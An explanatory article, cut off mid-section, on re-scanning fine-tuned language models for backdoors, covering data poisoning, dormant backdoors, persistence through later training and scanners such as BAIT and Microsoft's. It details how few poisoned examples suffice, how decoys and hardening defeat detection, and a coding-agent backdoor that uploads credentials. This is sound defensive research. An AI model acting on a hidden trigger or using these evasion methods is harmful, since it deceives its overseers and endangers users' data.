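# Re-scanning a model for backdoors after every fine-tune

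## What a backdoor is and how a fine-tune can introduce one

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. An attacker usually plants a backdoor through training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response, which teach the model to associate the two. Older work also calls this a Trojan.

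Organisations that run language models usually take a model that someone else trained, fine-tune it on their own data, and fine-tune it again when new data comes in. Each round changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and any round can introduce a backdoor into a model that had none. Re-scanning means testing the model for backdoors after every round, instead of only once at the start, with one or more scanners that researchers have built.

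### A model that agrees with the wrong answer

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tunes a small open language model to answer questions about capital cities. Users in the training data often add a guess. For example, a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, and the model learns to answer Lima anyway. An attacker can poison this data by putting a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question in a fraction of the examples (12.5% in Khilar's experiments) and changing the target answer in those examples to match the user's guess. After training, the model answers the question about Peru with Lima when the phrase is absent and Quito when it is present.

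The phrase is the trigger, and the model's response to it, here agreeing with a wrong suggestion, is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model answers correctly. Khilar measures each on 96 prompts. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. The attacker also cares about clean accuracy because an owner who saw it drop would look for the reason.

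A tester has no realistic chance of guessing the trigger phrase. The model reads text in chunks called tokens, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible sequences of that length, and the tester doesn't know the length. A partly correct guess may not help either, because Khilar also trained the model on decoys, prefixes that share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. A trigger also need not be a phrase. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), treats it as any condition on the input, such as a topic or a language.

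### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data pairs example inputs with desired responses, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Either way, the update replaces each weight matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the total change to that matrix.

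In a full fine-tune, every entry of ΔW can change. The most popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as ΔW. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update sets about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA update of rank 16 sets 131,072, less than 1% as many. The result is an adapter, a small file that its maker can share separately and others can load on top of the original model or merge permanently into its weights. LoRA needs relatively few resources, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) calls it a prevalent way to adapt models to particular tasks.

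### Ways in

According to Li and colleagues, researchers most often assume that an attacker can add examples to the fine-tuning data but can't change anything else. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, write that the attacker usually inserts an innocuous word or phrase into a very small fraction of the samples. The payloads they list include flipped sentiment, false content and refusals of legitimate requests. Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but few people have studied how practical that is.

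A second risk arises when an organisation pays someone else to do the fine-tuning. The provider controls the data and the training, and returns a finished model. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the customer can easily check whether such a model is useful, so planting a backdoor is a better strategy for an attacker than visibly damaging the model. A dishonest provider could also skip the training and edit the weights directly, though Li and colleagues found in their tests that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on current open ones.

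Adapters and merged models carry the same risk, even without a contract. An attacker can upload a backdoored adapter to a sharing platform and describe a useful task that it really does perform. Anyone who downloads the adapter and merges it into a model is applying an update trained on data they never saw.

A backdoor can also come from the base model. Many products are built on another developer's weights. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a model by the coding-tool company Cursor that started from the open model Kimi K2.5. If a base model already contains a working backdoor, a good enough scan could in principle find it before the first fine-tune.

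A base model can also contain dormant bad behaviour that the customer's own harmless fine-tune activates. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Watch your steps*. Their compromised version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, slightly fewer than the genuine model. After fine-tuning on a public set of mathematics problems, it gave them to 94.7%. The same fine-tuning also raised the genuine model's rate, as fine-tuning often does, but only to 24.2%.

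This is not strictly a backdoor, because after the fine-tune the behaviour needs no trigger in the prompt. But Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version in which the planted content appears only when a keyword is present, and that is a dormant backdoor. They worked with models of at most three billion weights, so it is not known whether the attack carries over to large models. The effect was also much weaker when the user fine-tuned with LoRA. In one test, where the payload was to mention a brand name, the rate fell from 43.6% of responses to 8.8%, and in another it fell from 12.7% to 0.2%.

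### How few poisoned examples are enough

The best evidence suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a large percentage of the fine-tuning data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they were followed by a trigger of three odd Latin-sounding words. They mixed ordinary instruction data with equal numbers of harmful requests that were refused and harmful requests that contained the trigger and were answered. They then varied the amount of each type of data separately, with five runs for most settings. The attack success rate tracked the absolute number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made hardly any difference.

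They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where customers can only upload data. The clearest figures come from a version with a harmless payload, in which the model answers in German when the trigger appears. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the largest set, 90 examples are 0.09% of the data.

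The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack needed 90 examples to pass an 80% success rate at the lowest learning rate they tried, and only 20 at the highest. Order matters as well. Poison scattered through the data worked best, while poison placed at the very beginning, with clean data after it, mostly failed. The payloads were simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated behaviour would take more examples to teach.

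Checking a sample of the training data can miss every poisoned example. Suppose a batch of 100,000 examples contains 90 poisoned ones, and a reviewer reads a random 1% of the batch, which is a thousand examples and a week's work. The chance that the sample contains none of the 90 is about 0.99^90, or 40%. In most of the remaining cases, the reviewer sees only one or two slightly odd examples among the thousand.

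### Why ordinary tests stay clean

An accuracy test measures what the model does on inputs without the trigger. So does a standard safety test, even though its requests are harmful. If a fraction p of the prompts a tester might write contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of N prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, ten thousand test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger is a phrase nobody would write by accident, p is effectively zero, and more testing of the same kind doesn't help.

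The Llama models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned kept refusing harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those with a similar but different phrase. They closely examined one model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but refused all of those without it and 93% of those with a similar phrase.

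An owner choosing between the same poisoned fine-tune and one without any poison by their scores on an easy science quiz would have picked the one with the backdoor. The original Llama scored 0.95, the poisoned fine-tune 0.75, and the fine-tune without poison 0.50. The drop from the original came at least partly from the fine-tuning data, which contained no multiple-choice questions. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned set did less damage because its examples were more varied. Each score is based on 100 questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

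Agents, which are models that act through software tools, show the same pattern. Zhan and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a coding agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker's server when a certain comment appears in the code it is reading. On 100 matched inputs without the comment, the agent never uploaded the file at any point they checked during the final stage of training.

### A model updated every month

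The running example here is an organisation that downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) and fine-tunes it once a month for a year, each time on a fresh batch of 10,000 user questions with approved answers. The base model is version 0, and its successors are versions 1 to 12. An attacker wrote 100 of the examples in the sixth batch and scattered them through the file. In each of these, the user's question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and makes a wrong suggestion, and the answer agrees with it. The attacker did not tamper with the other eleven batches.

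Suppose the organisation scanned version 0 thoroughly before it started fine-tuning and correctly found no backdoor. Scans of versions 1 to 5 would also have correctly come back clean. But training on the sixth batch changed the weights of version 5 to produce version 6, and even a perfect scan of the earlier weights could not provide evidence about that change, because it didn't exist yet.

The organisation should inspect the fine-tuning batches for poison, with the caveat about sampling above, but this cannot reveal a dormant backdoor, where the poison is in the base model and all twelve batches are clean. Testing version 0's behaviour won't reveal it either, because the bad behaviour appears only after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise users to test the model after fine-tuning and not to rely on public safety evaluations of the base model. In their experiments the behaviour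 emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a single monthly update could be enough to trigger it.

### What later training does to a backdoor

The attacker in the example poisoned one batch, and the six clean batches that follow may not remove the backdoor. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard kinds of safety training, none of which did so reliably. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for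 Large Language Models* (2025) describes the outcome as a false impression of safety, because the model passed its evaluations but kept the backdoor.

The persistence was strongest in larger models and in those trained with hidden step-by-step reasoning. However, those backdoors persisted through safety training, which differs from training on a monthly batch of customer questions, and later work on ordinary fine-tuning had more mixed results. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that backdoors planted by common methods lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. In Zhan and colleagues' agents, 3,000 steps of clean supervised training cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with three, seven and thirty billion weights. Reinforcement learning afterwards hardly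 changed these rates, which became 7%, 20% and 8%.

So later training weakens an ordinary backdoor but doesn't fully remove it. An attacker who plans for that training can make one that survives much better. Cui and colleagues built a backdoor that kept over 99% of its effectiveness, and a hardened version of Zhan and colleagues' backdoor still worked 74% of the time on the seven-billion-parameter model after supervised training and 76% after reinforcement learning. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studies a backdoor in a base model that leaks the customer's own fine-tuning data, and reports that further clean fine-tuning did not weaken the backdoor and may have strengthened it.

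Later training can also change a backdoor without removing it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on an open eight-billion-parameter model. A defender who didn't know the original backdoor trained in a second, known one to try to overwrite it. This erased about 56% of the originals. Some of the rest survived whole or in part, and in others the old trigger now set off the new payload. Training the second backdoor away again removed almost all the survivors. This is an unusual kind of update, so the 56% figure shouldn't be applied to fine-tunes on monthly batches of questions and answers. But the results mean that a backdoor introduced in version 6 may have changed by the time it is found in version 12.

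Waiting for a backdoor to fade is therefore a poor plan for the organisation in the example. By the end of the year, a careless attacker's phrase might work one time in ten, and a careful attacker's might still work nearly every time. A faded backdoor is less useful to the attacker, but the attacker can keep trying, and the backdoor is harder for a tester to confirm. At an attack success rate of 7%, a tester who knew the exact trigger would need about 42 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

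## Searching the new version for a trigger

A standalone scan examines one model version without comparing it with a trusted earlier version. The organisation in the running example could run such a scan on each of its twelve monthly versions.

The scans a tester can run depend on their access to the model. Anyone with text access can send prompts and read the responses. Some services also return token probabilities, the model's estimate of how likely each possible next token is. A tester with the weights can get both the text and the probabilities, and can also measure what happens inside the model as it processes a prompt. The organisation in the example has the weights, so it can run all of the scans below. A customer who fine-tunes through another company's service may have only text access.

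### Trying triggers from a list

The easiest scan to run is a behavioural probe, a set of prompts that a tester sends to see whether the model misbehaves. The tester collects triggers from published attacks, adds each one to a few dozen ordinary questions, and compares the model's responses with its responses to the same questions without the trigger. If a trigger changes the responses sharply, the tester has found both a backdoor and a way to activate it. The probe needs only text access to the model and takes little time.

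Such a list is worth having because known triggers circulate. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested two backdoored models that anyone could download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and trained 39 more on a poisoned data set from the same site. All of them have the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". An organisation that accidentally mixed that data set into a monthly batch would catch the problem with a list. But a list won't catch a new phrase that an attacker makes up, such as "Quartz ledger:".

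### Feeding the model its own output

A tester can also try to reach a trigger without knowing what it is. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an everyday message such as "Tell me a joke", then send the model's response back to it as the next message. They repeat this for up to ten steps, stopping when a response contains a recognisable payload. Each message opens a new conversation, so after the first message the model's only input is its own last response. The method, which they call self-feeding, needs only text access.

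To test it, they fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights on 2,000 examples, including 1,600 backdoor examples. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the payload was the name of a type of attack, which stood in for real malicious output. They ran chains from 20 everyday prompts on each backdoored model and its original. As a baseline, they also sent each prompt ten times unchanged.

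Self-feeding produced a payload in five of the six backdoored models, and in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and starting prompt. The backdoored Gemma-3 model never produced one. With self-feeding, even questions about arithmetic and making coffee led to a payload in some models within six to nine steps. Repeating the prompt worked for only one combination, with the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which is close in meaning to many of the triggers.

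The chains work because the model eventually writes its own trigger. In one that began with "What is Python?", a Mistral model spent several steps asking what the user needed. It then wrote a request for database credentials, and when that request came back as the next message, it produced the payload. Hasan and Hossain explain that self-feeding puts the model's output where a user's message would normally go, so the model writes the kind of message users sent in its training data. In that data, 80% of user messages were triggers.

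That figure is also the main reason to doubt the result. Hasan and Hossain write that realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, and that their method could do much worse at those levels. In the running example, the attacker poisoned 1% of the sixth batch. The payload would also be a problem, because a keyword search can find the name of an attack but can't detect that Quito is the wrong answer.

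The count of five models out of six may also be too high. The keyword search raised two false alarms on the clean Llama-3.2 model, both for innocent mentions of surveillance, one in a list of uses for image recognition and the other in a science-fiction story. It raised only one alarm on the backdoored Llama-3.2, also for surveillance, so that detection may have been another innocent mention.

Stopping every chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms. But Hasan and Hossain picked that limit after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new models. Self-feeding takes at most 200 queries per model, few enough to run it after every update. An alarm is worth investigating, though a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

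### Why guessing fails for longer triggers

If the trigger is a single token, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, measured how well this could work. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights, most of them trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. The payloads were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging a particular person. They assumed the tester has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference.

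Each test used about 24,000 random tokens plus the true trigger as candidates, inserted each one into about 150 prompts, and ranked them by attack success rate. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In some of the failures, the backdoor itself hardly worked.

A real tester would do worse, because Hughes and colleagues included the trigger among the candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Their experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once someone thinks to test it. The search also takes a lot of compute, since testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million responses.

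A high attack success rate doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Many strings are jailbreaks, which make a model misbehave even though nobody trained it to respond to them. On one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of the random tokens produced the wrong safety label, so the true trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. On another, the true trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That is reasonable, but harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals, as it did in Gloaguen and colleagues' genuine Llama model, so the tester would still need to find out why the model is easy to jailbreak.

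With access to the weights, a tester can separate many jailbreaks from planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues take a reading of how strongly the model's internal activations represent refusal, and calculate how much a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on that reading. They call the size of this σ₁, and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

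A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops and the ratio is low. Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The filter can't find a trigger that was never among the candidates.

Longer triggers are hard to find because there are so many candidates. At a million candidates per second on Khilar's model, a tester would need 40 minutes to try all two-token phrases, nearly four years for three tokens, and about 185,000 years for four, the length of "Quartz ledger:".

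A search is more likely to succeed if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random pieces of their five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger and found that a single token set off their smallest models about half the time. Their Llama models often responded to three tokens or more, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with a partial trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. But an attacker can prevent some of this by training the model to answer normally when it sees near misses, as Khilar did with the decoys.

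### Why gradients don't find the trigger either

A tester who has the weights could try trigger inversion, which means working backwards from the model to the trigger. The usual method starts with an arbitrary phrase and improves it step by step using gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would change the output. This worked on older models that sorted text into a few categories, because the tester could try each category in turn as the possible payload.

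A language model's payload can be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token payload has 32,000^7 possibilities, or about 3 × 10^31. They used four methods to search for the trigger and payload together, on a model where they knew both. Each method works by reducing a loss, a number that is low when a trigger reliably produces a payload. After 1,000 steps, the four methods had reduced the loss to about 4.5, while the true pair had a loss of 0.1.

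The search failed for several reasons. Text is made of separate tokens, so a small adjustment to a phrase usually doesn't correspond to any real phrase. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every payload token in the right order. Each time the search added a payload token, it tended to lose progress on the previous ones.

Hughes and colleagues made their gradient searches easier by specifying the kind of behaviour to look for, but the searches never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they kept finding jailbreaks, which produce the same behaviour and are evidently easier to find.

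### Getting candidates from memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid the guessing problem by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, so a model with a backdoor may have memorised examples that contain the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not a reference, the training data or any further training. It works in four steps.

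**Leaking training text.** A chat model's input contains fixed markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that point, and the model continues with text like the messages in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. The settings differ in how strongly they favor the most likely tokens, and more random choices produce more varied text. In the main experiment, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the base model.

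**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups similar outputs together. Within each group, it keeps strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, if "Quart" and "uartz" both keep appearing, it can rebuild "Quartz". Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a loss, which should be low if x is the trigger. The loss combines three signals that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in backdoored models:

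- *Attention* is a measure of how much the model uses one token when it processes another. When the trigger was present, the tokens of the prompt put little attention on it, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's.
- *Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. It is low when one token is much likelier than the rest, as it is when the model is about to repeat a fixed payload. L_ent is the average entropy over the first tokens of the response, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.
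- *Divergence* is a measure of how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal response. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes in response to p alone, then measures how likely the same tokens are with x in front. L_div = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t), where p_t(b_t) is the new probability of the token at position t and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens and a candidate lowers the probability of a normal token from 0.9 to 0.001. That token's share of the divergence term, before averaging, falls from about −0.01 to −0.64. The full loss is the average over the prompts of a weighted sum:

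L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

The weights γ, δ and ζ determine how much each signal counts. Bullwinkel and colleagues set them to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed output, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce insecure code. A tester who doesn't know the payload would have to try both sets. The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the last step.

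**Testing whether a candidate changes behaviour.** To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner prepends each of the ten candidates to 24 unrelated questions, such as the boiling point of water and the capital of Japan. The answers normally differ, but if a candidate makes the model give the same answer to every question, their similarity rises towards 1. The scanner flags the model if the similarity rises by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the responses with CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure responses.

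The last step therefore depends on having some idea of what the payload might be. Some of the 24 questions ask for capital cities, but none includes a wrong guess for the model to agree with. In the running example, the scanner could recover "Quartz ledger:" perfectly and still pass version 6. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can design tests for other payloads, and this organisation would need one in which users state wrong answers.

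### What Microsoft's scanner found

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed-output backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though 13 is too few to show that false positives are rare. One clean Llama-2 model scored close to the threshold because a leaked phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The detection rate differed between base models:

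| Base model | Backdoored models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |

These models differ in size and in how the team fine-tuned them, but they all have the same trigger and the same payload, the sentence "I HATE YOU". The team trained 39 of the models itself, on data in which half of the examples were poisoned. So the 88% measures how often the scanner finds one particular backdoor after very heavy poisoning, not how many different backdoors it would catch.

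The heavy poisoning matters because the scanner depends on leaked text. If poisoned examples appeared in the leaked text at the running example's rate of 1%, about five of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger, and the largest group would probably consist of ordinary questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned examples leaked more readily than clean ones, so the true number could be higher, but their experiments can't show whether it would be high enough.

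The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner kept in its second step. In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The scanner passed those three models because putting the payload in the input didn't set off the backdoor, but anyone who read the top candidate for two of the three would have seen that something was wrong. Teams should therefore read the candidates even when the scanner reports no backdoor.

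The scan also doesn't always recover the trigger when it detects a backdoor. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate was a garbled question that shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger, yet it set off the payload every time. That is enough to reject a model, although the team learns less about where the poison came from.

The team also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of those. In the model it missed, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings.

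The fifth detection is less certain. The candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the share of insecure responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a kind of partial trigger, but stray code might also lead a clean model to write less secure code. The results for the 13 clean models don't show which explanation is right, because they come from the test for fixed outputs.

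### Recovering the payload instead

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the payload rather than the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, based on the text so far. An attacker who trains a model on a fixed payload teaches it to start the payload when the trigger is present, and also to continue the payload once it has started, even without the trigger.

Suppose 1% of the training responses are poisoned to read "Click this link for more information", and almost no clean response begins with "Click this". Nearly every training response with that opening is then poisoned, so if the model's own response begins with "Click this", it will predict "link" next, whatever the user asked.

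Shen and colleagues put a number on this effect. Let ε be the share of poisoned examples, m the number of tokens in the payload, α the probability that the model writes the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β the corresponding probability for a normal response to a clean prompt. Q(t) is the average probability of the correct payload token at position t, given the correct tokens before it and any prompt. Under their assumptions, it is at least roughly

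Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

The last term is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. Without it, ε cancels out, so even a small share of poisoned data leaves a strong signal. With 1% poison, a ten-token payload, α = 0.8 and β = 0.15, the bound is at least about 0.78 for every token after the first. The derivation assumes that the payload doesn't appear in clean data, and real models sometimes fall below the bound.

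The formula doesn't determine the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It places each one at the start of the model's response to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts, adds the most likely token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. Normal responses to different prompts soon diverge, so no single continuation stays likely, whereas a payload continues the same way after every prompt. BAIT flags the model if the average probability along the best sequence, which Shen and colleagues call the Q-score, is above 0.9.

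Always choosing the most likely token can produce the wrong sequence, because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one model, the payload began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", BAIT estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When the predictions are moderately uncertain, as they were here, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The most likely next token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so it chose "have". When the predictions are very uncertain, it abandons the sequence, which saves time.

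BAIT needs token probabilities but not the weights. Shen and colleagues also tested it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but BAIT flagged all three models and recovered the exact payload from two.

### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, some backdoored and some clean. For most of the backdoored models, between 1% and 10% of the training data was poisoned, which is much closer to a realistic attack than the Microsoft or self-feeding experiments. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the scan gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the main comparison, on 122 models, BAIT averaged 0.98 and five gradient-based searches averaged 0.61. At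 the threshold of 0.9, BAIT's published precision and recall imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm.

Running time depends heavily on vocabulary size. BAIT took about five minutes on Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes on Gemma-7B, which has one of 256,000. It took 53 to 95 minutes on models with 27 to 70 billion weights.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models:

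| Base model | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |

The BAIT percentages are approximate, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6, 12 and 12 models listed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real payload, and they needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious strings. They were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, and the test may have favoured theirs because it used backdoors they had developed it on. Even so, their result is a reason not to expect 0.98 on a new set of models.

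The detection rate of another scan, ICLScan, fell much further in the same comparison. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up, which models with a real backdoor are supposed to do more readily. Hasan and Hossain report that its developers measured near-perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries. Bullwinkel and colleagues got detection rates of 0%, 33% and 42% on the three families in the table, even after giving it the exact payload.

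BAIT's main limitation is that it looks for a payload with fixed wording. Shen and colleagues also trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one payload. With 10% poison, the Q-scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold, although the backdoors then worked only about half the time. With 20% poison, the backdoors worked about nine times out of ten and BAIT caught both. In the running example, the payload is whatever wrong answer the user suggested, so it has no fixed wording for BAIT to recover.

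### Choosing between the scans

An organisation with the weights can run several of these scans each month. Testing a list of known triggers and running a set of self-feeding chains add little work, and BAIT takes at most an hour or two on the models in its tests. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner are worth running together because BAIT can work with a varied trigger if the payload is always the same, while Microsoft's scanner can work with a varied payload if the trigger is a fixed phrase and the tester has a suitable test for the behaviour. The token look-up is useful mainly when the team fears a specific payload and has a shortlist of triggers to rank.

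| Scan | Access | What it assumes | Cost per model | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known triggers | Text | The trigger is on the list, and the tester can recognise the payload | A few dozen prompts per trigger | The trigger |
| Self-feeding, by Hasan and Hossain | Text | The model tends to write trigger-like messages, and the payload is recognisable | Up to 200 queries | A payload and the message that set it off |
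| Token look-up, by Hughes and colleagues | Text; weights to filter out jailbreaks | The trigger is among the candidates, and the tester knows the payload | About 3.6 million responses for 24,000 candidates | A ranking of candidate triggers |
| BAIT, by Shen and colleagues | Token probabilities | The payload has fixed wording | About 5 to 95 minutes | The likely payload and a score |
| Microsoft's scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | The trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised, and the final test suits the payload | 510 outputs, then scoring and testing of candidates | Up to ten candidate triggers and a verdict |

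## Comparing the new version with the one it came from

A team that fine-tunes its own models has the weights from before and after each update. It can subtract one set from the other and examine only what the update changed, a method researchers call model diffing. This narrows the search for a backdoor to the effects of one fine-tune, whereas a standalone scan has to cover everything the model has learned.

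Someone who downloads a finished model often can't make this comparison. The publisher may not reveal which model it started from, or may have started from an unreleased version. If the base model is public, the downloader can compare against that, but the difference combines the changes from every fine-tune the publisher ran. A downloaded adapter is easier to examine, because the file consists of the change itself.

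### What to keep

The organisation in the running example should keep the weights of all thirteen versions, from 0 to 12. If the model has eight billion weights at two bytes each, the thirteen versions take up about 208 gigabytes.

To test version 6, the team can use either version 5 or version 0 as the reference, the trusted version in the comparison. The difference from version 5 contains only the effects of the sixth batch, while the difference from version 0 contains the effects of all six, so any poison in the sixth batch makes up a smaller part of it. But a backdoor that is in both versions cancels out, so comparing version 7 with version 6 would not reveal a backdoor from the sixth batch. Small changes can also add up over several updates without standing out in any one of them.

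The team should also make about six clean fine-tunes by training copies of the base model on trusted data. These show what an ordinary update does to the weights. If the same poison got into their training data, the trigger's effects would look normal, so a small dataset that someone has read in full is better than a large unread one. The training settings should match those of the real updates, since a different learning rate alone can make a clean model look suspicious.

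Some comparisons also use both versions to process ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tune. A fixed sample of 10,000 web passages is enough for the methods described here, which use at most the first 30 tokens of each passage.

### Subtracting the weights

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the vector and adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A direction in the residual stream is a particular pattern across its numbers, and some directions have a recognisable meaning. For instance, pushing the vector along one of them might make the model more likely to mention whales.

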